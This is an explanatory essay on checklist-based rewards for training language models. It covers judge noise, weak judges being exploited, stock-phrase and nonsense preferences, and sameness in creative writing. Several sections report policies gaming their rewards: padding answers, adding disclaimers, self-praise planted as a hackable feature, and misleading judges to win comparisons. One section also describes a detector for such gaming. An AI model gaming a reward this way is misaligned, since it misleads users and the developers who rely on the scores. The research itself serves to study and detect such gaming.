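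Longer checklists reduce independent noise, but the halo effect can make a judge's errors on one draft rise and fall together. With seven equal criteria and a correlation of 0.3 between any two errors, the noise is 0.19, larger than the true spread.

### Repeating the score

Random errors mainly slow training down, and a developer can reduce them by having the judge score each draft several times and averaging the results. If σ_random measures the part of the error that changes from run to run and σ_shared the part that stays the same, the noise after n runs is

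√(σ_shared² + σ_random² / n)

If the noise of 0.12 is entirely random, averaging four runs halves it to 0.06. If half of its variance comes from errors that recur in every run, averaging four runs reduces it only to about 0.095, and no number of runs will bring it below about 0.085.

On clear criteria, most of a judge's errors probably recur when it is run again. Agreement of 0.983 between runs implies that chance changes fewer than 1 in 100 verdicts. A judge that consistent could still get 10% of verdicts wrong, and nearly all of those errors would recur on every run. Repeating runs helps more when scores are finely graded, as with the marks out of 100 in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*.

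Rating errors do the most damage when they consistently favour some drafts over others, because training then pushes in the same wrong direction every time. A preference for length is an obvious example. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical prompts with different judges. Before training, 4% of its responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, between 16% and 97% did, depending on which of four judges supplied the rewards. Averaging those judges' scores would have made the preference for long answers more stable without removing it.

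### Changing the judge during training

In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by keeping the checklists fixed and training with five judges in turn. Each judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall rating. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The gap between the models trained with the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. On a multiple-choice science test, the trained models scored between 0.345 and 0.406.

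Averaging two judges' ratings worked less well than using the better judge alone. Training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge gave a HealthBench score of 0.296, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.338, and their average gave 0.307. The researchers then excluded the roughly 5% of drafts on which the two judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. They replaced each disputed reward with the mean of the other rewards in its group, which set the draft's advantage to zero. This raised the score to 0.347.

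They also tried weighting each judge by its confidence. The software uses the probabilities a judge assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5 to compute the mean rating and the variance V, then gives the judge a weight of 1 / (1 + V). If one judge is certain of a 4 and another is evenly split between 2 and 4, their weights are 1 and 0.5, and the combined rating is 3.67 instead of the unweighted 3.5. Weighting alone, with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini as judges, led to a score of 0.330, slightly worse than using DeepSeek-V3.1 by itself. The best version, which both weighted judges and removed disputed drafts, reached 0.364. GPT-4o mini also graded the test, as it did for *Rubrics as Rewards*. On the science test, the advantage over the best single judge was only 0.006.

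A more accurate judge doesn't guarantee better training either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on medicine and science, a 20-billion-parameter judge was less accurate, measured against the majority opinion of three stronger models, when it gave scores from 0 to 10 instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Policies trained on the scores still did better in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins, because the scores produced fewer ties and so more groups of responses provided a training signal. Asking for the verdict before the explanation also worked best in 12 of 16 comparisons, although Wolfe reports that explaining first makes a score more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a poor explanation can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

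Removing disputed drafts is riskier for stories than for medical answers. Judges may disagree about a medical answer because one of them missed an error, and removing that answer loses little. But they may disagree about a story because it does something unusual. If such stories are consistently removed, training will reinforce only the kinds of story that every judge already likes.

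## How can the checklist score rise while the answers get worse?

A judge's mistakes change during training because the policy keeps changing what it writes and the reward favours whatever the judge overrates. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published a detailed measurement of this effect. They separate two ways a score can rise without better answers. The judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the answers may meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the checklist doesn't cover. Their experiments used medical and scientific questions, not creative writing.

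### One judge for training, three for checking

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 scientific ones. Each prompt had its own checklist, and the reward was the share of items the answer satisfied. For each subject, they trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three more capable models from different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged the same answers against the same checklists. The panel was not used in training, so the policy could not learn its weaknesses. Only the judges differ, so any gap between the training score and the panel's score must come from their verdicts.

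Before training, the researchers compared both training judges with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained model's answers:

| Training judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
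| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Both judges wrongly credit criteria more often than they wrongly reject them. The first error is more dangerous because it rewards the policy for something it hasn't done. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a candidate judge that the researchers didn't use, wrongly credited 37.1% of the medical criteria and wrongly rejected only 1.0%.

### The exploitation rate

These figures describe a policy that has not yet adapted to its judge. To see what happens as it adapts, the researchers had the policy answer 300 test prompts after every 25 training steps. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

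exploitation rate = Σ w (newly credited and rejected by all three) / Σ w (all newly credited)

For example, suppose the judge newly credits a lighthouse story with an unresolved ending (2 points), a motive shown through action (2 points) and a sensory image (1 point). If all three panel members find no motive, the rate is 2/5, or 40%. If even one of them accepts the motive, the rate is zero, so the measure is deliberately cautious.

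With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit was for criteria that none of the stronger judges thought the answers met. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The rate of false credits can rise even if the policy isn't gaming the judge more. If a policy gains 60 sound credits and 40 false ones early on, then 20 sound and 40 false ones later, the rate rises from 40% to 67% although the number of false credits is the same. The overall scores are clearer evidence. In medicine with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

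Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, followed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then lost some of that gain in the second half of training and ended at 0.277. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

Making the policy larger didn't help. With the weak judge in medicine, the rate rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper decline in separate experiments on medicine and science. In science, a stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak while the training judge's score kept rising.

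Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel is itself made of models. They tested it against about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each subject, using a measure that gives equal weight to passes and failures. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits counted as its errors may be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o mini, the weak judge, was only four to six points behind, so this test is a poor guide to how much more the policy would exploit it.

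The researchers had the resources for only one training run per setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. The rise with the weak judge is large and recurs in both subjects and at three model sizes, so it deserves more confidence than the smaller differences.

### What the judges wrongly accepted

The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. A language model described why each mistake happened, and another sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The examples in this table are invented, to show what the same mistakes might look like in a story:

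| Mistake | Share | Invented example from creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a last decision that is surprising and follows from the letter. The keeper burns the boat, which is surprising but has nothing to do with the letter. |
| Crediting unstated content | 34.6% | The criterion requires the keeper to tell her brother that she forgives him. She puts his letter in a drawer, and the judge infers forgiveness. |
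| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires a storm that forces the keeper to break a promise. The story has a storm and a promise, but she keeps it. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. A better judge seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds, so a developer who upgrades the judge should still look for all three.

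*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related error, "vacuous credit", in which a judge accepts a generic statement that leaves out the required information or action. If "the letter changed everything" scores as high as a scene that reveals the letter's contents, the reward gives the policy no incentive to write the better draft.

### A warning sign from the policy itself

Having three leading models check every criterion throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that requires no outside judge, and found one in the policy's own probabilities. They put the checklist in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt. Software then calculates how probable those answers are under the policy with the checklist and without it:

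Δ = average of [ℓ(answer, given the prompt) − ℓ(answer, given the prompt and checklist)]

Here ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability of each token. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the checklist and 0.4 without it, Δ is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or about −0.22. The researchers call Δ the self-internalization gap. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the checklist what it would write with it.

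In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end, so it could not be used to detect the problem.

Stopping on this signal would have helped more by saving computation than by preserving quality. Across the three model sizes in medicine, it would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 points out of 100, while stopping when the training judge's score was highest would have lowered it by 0.45 to 1.81 points.

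To check the method, the researchers also had the panel score answers the policy wrote while seeing the checklist. Even before training, these answers scored 0.75 in medicine, whereas the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the checklist. The model could evidently meet most of the criteria once it had seen them, which fits the earlier evidence from *Writer-R1* that much of a checklist's benefit comes from giving it to the model as a brief.

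The gap can't reveal a bad checklist, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the checklist it was given. In medicine, with the stronger judge, the gap was still narrowing when training ended. But by then the same panel, judging without the checklist, preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's.

### Better by the checklist, worse without it

For this comparison, the researchers took 500 medical prompts and the policy trained with the stronger judge. With the checklist, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the base model, meaning the policy before training, on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the checklist:

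| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| **Overall** | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges worked without a checklist, but their instructions leaned towards short answers. Conciseness and relevance were two of the five qualities they had to rate, and under the instructions a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the base model's, at 5,778 characters against 2,086. Different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal, and no human readers made the same comparison. Still, all three judges gave the trained model a lower overall rating than the base model, by 0.7 to 1.4 points.

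The fall in correctness also needs careful interpretation because the rating scale counted errors, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same proportion of mistakes would get a lower mark. When the researchers followed individual prompts through training, answers that met more of the criteria requiring something to be included tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The answers seem to have become less correct mainly because they became longer.

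The makeup of the checklists may explain this. A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for these prompts by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward including something, which the researchers call presence-based, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward avoiding an error or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that were satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

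Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual statements, which made up nearly half the weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. Disclaimers are easier to add than the right facts because they fit almost any medical answer.

The imbalance is hard to avoid. A checklist's author can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way an answer could mislead. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) gives an example from medical coding. An answer listed the external cause of an injury as the patient's principal diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. The answer still met all four criteria because the checklist required only that the code appear. A model writing checklists may add negative criteria, but these apply only to the errors they describe.

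Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a correlation. They didn't train a policy on more balanced checklists, which would have tested it directly. They also found that a stronger judge helps even when the checklist is incomplete. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine with the stronger judge, compared with 2.26 with the weak one, and by 0.31 in science, compared with 1.65. But even in science, the trained model won the checklist-free comparison on only 37.6% of prompts.

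### Missing criteria or a faulty sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal in medicine with a different small model, but attributes it to the plain weighted sum. In one example, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two criteria physicians wrote for the case. One of these was to avoid burying an emergency referral in verbose text.

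The researchers also tested the reward before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore increase its reward by dropping the advice and mentioning a symptom.

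Changing only how the verdicts were combined recovered part of the lost quality, as an earlier section described, whereas halving the maximum answer length recovered almost none. This is good evidence that an answer loses few points for an important omission when the verdicts are summed.

Other results in the same paper support Mahmoud and colleagues. Adding a recommendation for a needless high-risk test did not lower an answer's score, because no criterion covered it, so no way of combining the existing verdicts could have penalised it. Adding one criterion, that the answer stay on topic and suit the person asking, while keeping the plain sum raised the score on physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. The missing criteria and the plain sum both seem to matter, and correcting either one left the policy well below the untrained model.

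### Planting a weakness on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's weaknesses, so nobody can say exactly when the policy finds one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by planting a known weakness. Their system, called CHERRL, uses one judge to score each answer against its checklist and another to look for a single irrelevant feature:

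reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from the first judge, and b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The policy receives only the total, while the researchers can see both parts. The four features were certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each feature, once on instruction following and once on medical questions, for a total of eight runs.

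In six of the eight, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the total reward rose while the clean score stalled or fell. The researchers considered gaming to have started once the bonus had opened a clear gap between the total reward and the clean score, and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. This happened as early as step 68 and as late as step 478.

The policy found a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good answers early in training. It took 68 steps to find warm closings in medical answers. Self-praise, which at first was more common in poor answers, took 460 steps to find in medicine and 478 in instruction following. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer who stopped either self-praise run at step 300 would have seen nothing wrong, so relying on a short trial is risky.

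Once gaming began, it usually spread quickly, except with the layout feature, which the small model had trouble producing even when prompted to. With a larger bonus, the policy found a feature sooner, but the layout didn't spread any faster.

Self-praise did the most damage in medicine. The model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted feature and 42.8 before training. Such damage could fail to show up on a general test. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored higher (10.5) than the one trained without a planted feature (8.5).

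Wang and colleagues also built an automated detector, a language model with tools for reading the training log. The log contains the prompts, answers, checklists and total rewards, but not the clean scores. The detector compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what is spreading, and searches for the step where it began. It detected gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps, with most of the error coming from the gradual layout run. Two simpler monitors, which examined a fixed sample of steps one at a time, each missed the gaming in three of the six runs.

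This is encouraging for detecting gaming that leaves a visible trace, such as a repeated phrase. But the researchers tested the detector only on runs where gaming had occurred, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Each run also had only one planted feature, while a real judge has many overlapping weaknesses. The Rubicon and Kimi K2 papers do report self-praise that arose without planting.

### Does this happen in creative writing?

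*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the same kind of reward for writing and did not find the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine. Without using a checklist, two judges compared 300 pairs of texts from the trained and untrained models. One judge preferred the trained model 292 times and never the untrained one. The other preferred the trained model 266 times and the untrained one 4 times.

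The researchers also scored answers on four general criteria, including whether the answer addressed the main request first and avoided repetition. After training with the plain sum, this score changed as follows:

| Kind of text | Before training | Average change over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 |

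About half of the 200 writing prompts came from a creative writing benchmark and the rest from WritingBench, so they covered practical documents as well as fiction. The writing checklists, like the medical ones, consisted of positive criteria. So rewarding a text mostly for what it includes doesn't always make it worse.

The researchers say the reason for the improvement "remains open". It may be partly because writing criteria are harder to satisfy just by mentioning them. Merely naming a checklist item raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine but by only 1.3 in writing, too little to distinguish from zero. The untrained model also scored lowest in writing, so it may have had more room to improve. No one has directly tested either explanation.

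The incentive to pad also exists in writing. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the reward by 18.9 points, almost as much as in medicine. It also made texts fail the check for repetition and unhelpful material more often than in any of the other three fields. A lighthouse story could probably also gain from extra images and memories, since only 2 of the checklist's 10 points, for avoiding dialogue and stock phrases, reward leaving something out. This is a conjecture, and the writing results give some reason to doubt that the additions would do more harm than good.

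They are inconclusive because both judges were models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons by producing text that misled the judge instead of fulfilling the request. Their judges gave overall scores rather than checklist verdicts, but the result shows that a high win rate with a model judge can be worthless as evidence of good writing.

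The judge's errors seem more likely than the reversal to carry over to fiction. A judge that accepts half of a compound criterion has misread it, whatever the subject. Crediting unstated content is less clearly an error in fiction. A medical answer fails if it leaves a warning unstated, but a story may be better for leaving forgiveness unstated, and the judge has to infer the forgiveness to appreciate the story.

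Nobody has yet measured the exploitation rate for stories, and it might be a less reliable measure for them. It counts a credit as false only if all three panel members reject it. If they read a story's subtext differently, they will seldom be unanimous, so a policy could exploit its judge for a long time while the rate stayed low.

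## What do checklists miss or misjudge in creative prose?

A judge that has to infer what a story leaves unsaid may also infer a meaning that isn't there. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found a case of this in OpenAI's GPT models.

### Nonsense that sounds literary

Heilig began with a plain passage in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made it steadily more far-fetched by adding words from categories such as bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The most extreme versions were close to gibberish, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". He asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10, and repeated the tests many times.

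*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, found that the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. The tests reported in March 2026 covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. The effect wasn't limited to judgments of style. When Heilig added nonsense to an argument, the models sometimes rated the argument higher and sometimes lower.

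The report gives the direction of the effect but no average scores, so the strength of the preference is unclear. Even a weak preference could matter in training. If eight drafts are otherwise equal and the judge gives the most ornate one an extra tenth of a point, the advantage formula turns that tenth into a large advantage for that draft.

Heilig's ratings show how models judge prose, but not how OpenAI trained them. They therefore can't establish a popular explanation for GPT-5's prose, which is that OpenAI used other models to judge it during training and GPT-5 learned to write what models rate highly and people find incoherent. The models could also have learned from ordinary books and reviews that rare words and abstractions tend to go with literary praise. Heilig found the models' preference in successive versions, and he warns that it could pass from one version to the next when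 developers use models to judge each other's work. But successive versions would also share the preference if they had all learned it from the same books.

After his first publication, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that somebody at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. The report includes no reply from OpenAI. Even if he is right, recognising particular phrases wouldn't remove the underlying preference. The tests end with GPT-5.4, so they don't show whether later models share it. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, doubts that people are so different from the models. Human ratings of the same sentences would help settle that.

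Heilig asked for a single mark, but using the lighthouse checklist instead would offer little protection against nonsense. Suppose a fifth draft consists of 900 words of nonsense addressed to "you", with no dialogue. It earns 1 point for length, 2 for the second person, 1 for having no dialogue and 1 for avoiding stock phrases. It may also earn 2 for an unresolved ending, since nothing in it is resolved. Its reward would then be 0.7, compared with 0.5 for draft D, which is a story. A careful judge might decide that an ending can only be unresolved if the story has raised a question, which would lower the fifth draft's reward to 0.5, the same as D's.

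None of the seven criteria requires the sentences to make sense, because checklist writers take that for granted. A developer could add a criterion that a reader must be able to say what each sentence means. That would work for most stories but would also penalise some good experimental prose.

The worry isn't purely hypothetical, since WritingBench's criteria didn't catch the gibberish from Jia and colleagues' scalar-trained policy.

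### Measuring stock phrases

The opposite fault is prose made of phrases that everyone has read before, which many readers now call slop when a model has written it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measures one part of it. A language model lists the clichés in a text, defined as ready-made phrases that have lost their impact through overuse ("My heart raced" is one example). The measure is then

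cliché density = 100 × (words in clichés) / (all words in the text)

In a 900-word story with six clichés of five words each, clichés make up 3.3% of the words. This density is more informative than the yes-or-no criterion on the lighthouse checklist, which deducts one point whether the story has one stock phrase or sixty. But as a reward it would be easy to game. The policy could lower the density to 1.7% by doubling the story's length while keeping the same six clichés.

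Experienced readers also object to more than clichés. In the same study, three readers with graduate training in creative writing compared two imitations of the novelist Junot Díaz, one by a human writer with similar training and one by a model fine-tuned for the task. All three thought the model's passage was closer to Díaz's style. One praised its fragments, parentheses and slang, and found the human writer's passage too restrained, formal and deliberately poetic. This reader was objecting to the voice, which a count of stock phrases would not measure.

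A single pair of passages can't show how often this happens, and the readers were judging imitation, which is narrower than literary quality. But the example does show a difficulty for checklists, since a policy could meet criteria requiring fragments and Spanish slang without sounding anything like Díaz.

### Can words carry the concept?

A criterion is useful only if its wording gives the judge the idea its author had in mind. Spangher and colleagues tested how well language models can pass such ideas to each other. Their method works like a guessing game:

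1. One model, the transmitter, receives a prompt that describes a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. It labels a set of texts yes or no.
2. A second model, the receiver, sees the texts and labels but not the prompt. It writes a prompt that would have produced those labels.
3. The transmitter applies both prompts to new texts, and the researchers measure how much one set of labels reveals about the other.

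The measure is mutual information:

I(m; m′) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here m and m′ are the labels under the original and the reconstructed prompt, and the sum covers the four combinations of yes and no. If half the labels are yes and the two prompts agree on every text, I is 1 bit. Agreement on 90% of texts gives 0.53 bits, 60% gives 0.03, and 50%, the rate expected from guessing, gives 0.

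A poor result could just mean the original prompt was badly worded, so the researchers first searched for the best wording. They collected short fragments of instructions that reliably improved a model's labels, and combined the ones that worked best together. They also estimated how much they might gain from fragments they hadn't found, with a method ecologists use to count unseen species. If many fragments have turned up only once, many more are probably still missing.

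The researchers then repeated the game with 14 models of between 1.2 and 73 billion parameters, and plotted recovery against each model's general capability. Recovery was still rising at the most capable model for some concepts, but levelled off for others. The researchers compared these ceilings with the recovery that the best models reached on simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They treated a concept as capped if even the upper estimate of its ceiling was below that level.

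| Result | Concepts | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Already reaches the reference | 321 | Local patterns, such as a set-up and punchline or an ending |
| Still rising with capability | 884 | Structure across a whole text, such as consistent worldbuilding |
| Capped | 65 | Awareness of identities and social groups, such as comic voice or a community's in-jokes |

The researchers tried several ways to raise the capped concepts, but none worked. Giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 made no difference. With GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models, all 65 stayed below the reference. The researchers also tested 449 concepts with four worked examples added to the prompt, two labelled yes and two labelled no. Recovery rose by only 0.006 bits with the two largest transmitters and fell slightly with the three smaller ones.

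The 76% figure for human agreement is based on 37 of the 65 capped concepts, because the researchers found no studies of human agreement on the other 28. Agreement was high on 8 of the 37, moderate on 20 and low on 9. People agree well, for example, on whether a television scene is a parody and on whom a dark joke targets.

Readers may also disagree about a criterion that models all apply in the same way. Human studies exist for 679 of the concepts that models convey or may come to convey, and people agree poorly on 53% of these, including how funny a joke is.

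### What this means for a checklist

For most fiction, the capped concepts are a smaller obstacle than the larger group of 884 that are still rising. The capped concepts make up only 5% of the total and come mostly from humour, peer review and newspaper front pages, with a few from creative writing. Those still rising include much of what a novelist would call craft, such as whether a scene has an objective, a conflict and a change. On the lighthouse checklist, a judge can probably apply the criterion about the ending as its author meant it, but the criterion about motive may depend more on how capable the judge is.

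Comic stories are harder to judge with a checklist. Suppose the lighthouse prompt asked for one and a developer added "has a distinctive comic voice" to the checklist. Each model labels the capped concepts as consistently as any others, but the largest models' labels agree least on these concepts. Each model therefore seems to apply its own stable standard for comic voice. The policy would learn its judge's standard, and averaging repeated verdicts from that judge wouldn't prevent this.

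A developer might break comic voice into items that models handle well, such as a joke with a set-up and a punchline in every scene. The judge would then be more reliable, but it would be checking for jokes, and a narrator can be very funny without telling any.

These results have three limitations. First, the receiver had to state the concept as a rule in words, which a policy doesn't have to do. Training adjusts the policy directly, so the policy might learn comic voice from well-chosen rewards even if no model could describe it. Second, the experiment tested communication between models, whereas a checklist often comes from a person. Third, a wrong rule can score well if both models apply it, and a rule such as "longer than average" is easy for one model to convey to the other.

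Individual classifications are less certain than the totals. When the researchers resampled their data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same group. That is more than twice the number of capped concepts, so the study is stronger evidence that some concepts are capped than that any particular concept is.

*SAGE* (2026), which used language models to score 100 English short stories, found a similar divide in the writing itself. Model-written stories came close to human ones in portraying emotion and psychology, but the gap was about twice as large in cultural critique and philosophical depth. They scored below even commercial genre fiction on all three measures. *SAGE* attributes this to qualities that require a writer to take a stance and that a model can't pick up from surface patterns.

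The scores don't fully support that explanation. Human literary experts did not rate the stories, although the direction of the scores matched the views of literary scholars in 13 of 15 pairs. If the scores are right, judging models can detect when a story lacks depth, even though writing models can't yet produce it. A checklist could use that ability if depth were one of its criteria.

Originality is a worse case, because both models and people have trouble judging it. Originality of premise is one of the capped concepts, and human raters had a kappa of only 0.19 on it. This may be partly because originality depends on how a text compares with others. A judge that reads a single story about a lighthouse keeper can't tell how many similar stories came before it.

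### Why the reward ignores repetition

The satisfied share depends only on the prompt and the draft. If the policy writes story y with probability π(y), its expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

No term in this sum compares one story with another, so variety does not raise J. J is 1.0 whether a policy writes a thousand different stories that satisfy every criterion or writes one such story a thousand times with the names changed.

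Small differences in score reduce variety further. Suppose one plot scores 1.0 and a hundred others, just as good to most readers, score 0.98 because the judge's confidence in them is slightly lower. The policy can then raise J only by writing the first plot more often, and J is highest when it writes nothing else. The advantage formula magnifies these differences, which speeds up the shift toward that plot.

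The penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model restrains this, but it doesn't create variety that was never there. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where π_ref(y) is how often the reference copy writes story y. Two stories with equal rewards keep their original proportions. If the reference copy writes about a storm ten times as often as about a calm sea, so will the trained policy. With β at 0.01, an extra 0.02 for the storm would raise the ratio from 10 to 1 to about 74 to 1.

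Comparing drafts in pairs doesn't solve the problem either. Two nearly identical drafts can both beat all the others, and an equally good draft that takes a different approach gets no extra credit for being different.

In medicine, where much of the evidence on checklist rewards comes from, ignoring variety does little harm. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that variation counts as an error when the question has a correct answer and as a virtue in creative writing. Patients who ask about the same safe dose should all get the same answer, while people who ask for a story should get different ones, but the formula treats both cases alike.

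### How similar the texts are

Language models often give very similar responses when they are given the same request repeatedly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. They then converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the 50 responses had an average similarity above 0.8.

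Responses paired at random from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Comparing against these pairs exaggerates the effect, because most of them answered different requests. A fairer baseline would be the similarity among 50 people's responses to the same request, since people writing a slogan for a phone case would also repeat each other to some extent.

Different models also produced similar text. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors fell into two clusters, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a set of phone cases.

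A sampling method designed to increase variety produced fewer nearly identical pairs, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared them with model scores, which tracked the human ratings less closely when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. This matters because drafts in the same group are often similar in quality. If a judge scores one of two equally good stories slightly higher, training pushes the policy away from the other.

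These models date from 2025 or earlier, but later ones also have recognisable habits. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, guessed which company's model had written a text. They told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google apart almost perfectly. According to the models' explanations, GPT relies on aphorisms, Claude uses dry wit and ends quietly, and Gemini piles up adjectives and clichés. The texts included news articles as well as fiction.

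If the companies' styles are so easy to tell apart, models don't all write alike, at least in style. But each company's models repeat their own habits, which a checklist can't detect because the judge scores one story at a time. A quiet ending may be exactly right for the lighthouse story, and the judge would have good reason to reward it. It becomes a mannerism only when most of a model's stories end that way.

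### Where the sameness begins

Not all of this similarity comes from checklists. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) measured the similarity of responses after each stage of training in two families of openly documented models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. The models first learned to follow instructions by imitating examples, then learned from preferences, and finally learned by reinforcement with rewards that a program could check. After the first stage, the average similarity between responses was already above 0.7 for most requests. The later stages raised it only modestly, and the requests with the most uniform responses stayed largely the same throughout.

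The examples in the first stage might have taught the models to repeat themselves, so the researchers tested that separately. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model, which had only learned to continue text, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still favoured one image for each of four topics. It learned the format of a metaphor from the examples, but the favoured images must have come from its earlier training.

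Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48–92% of the model's new metaphors, depending on the topic. When it used the model's sixth choice, that image appeared in only 1–12%. The model didn't adopt food images at all. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still used a river in 48% of its metaphors for time. The researchers had to add five to seven copies of an unlikely metaphor to change the result.

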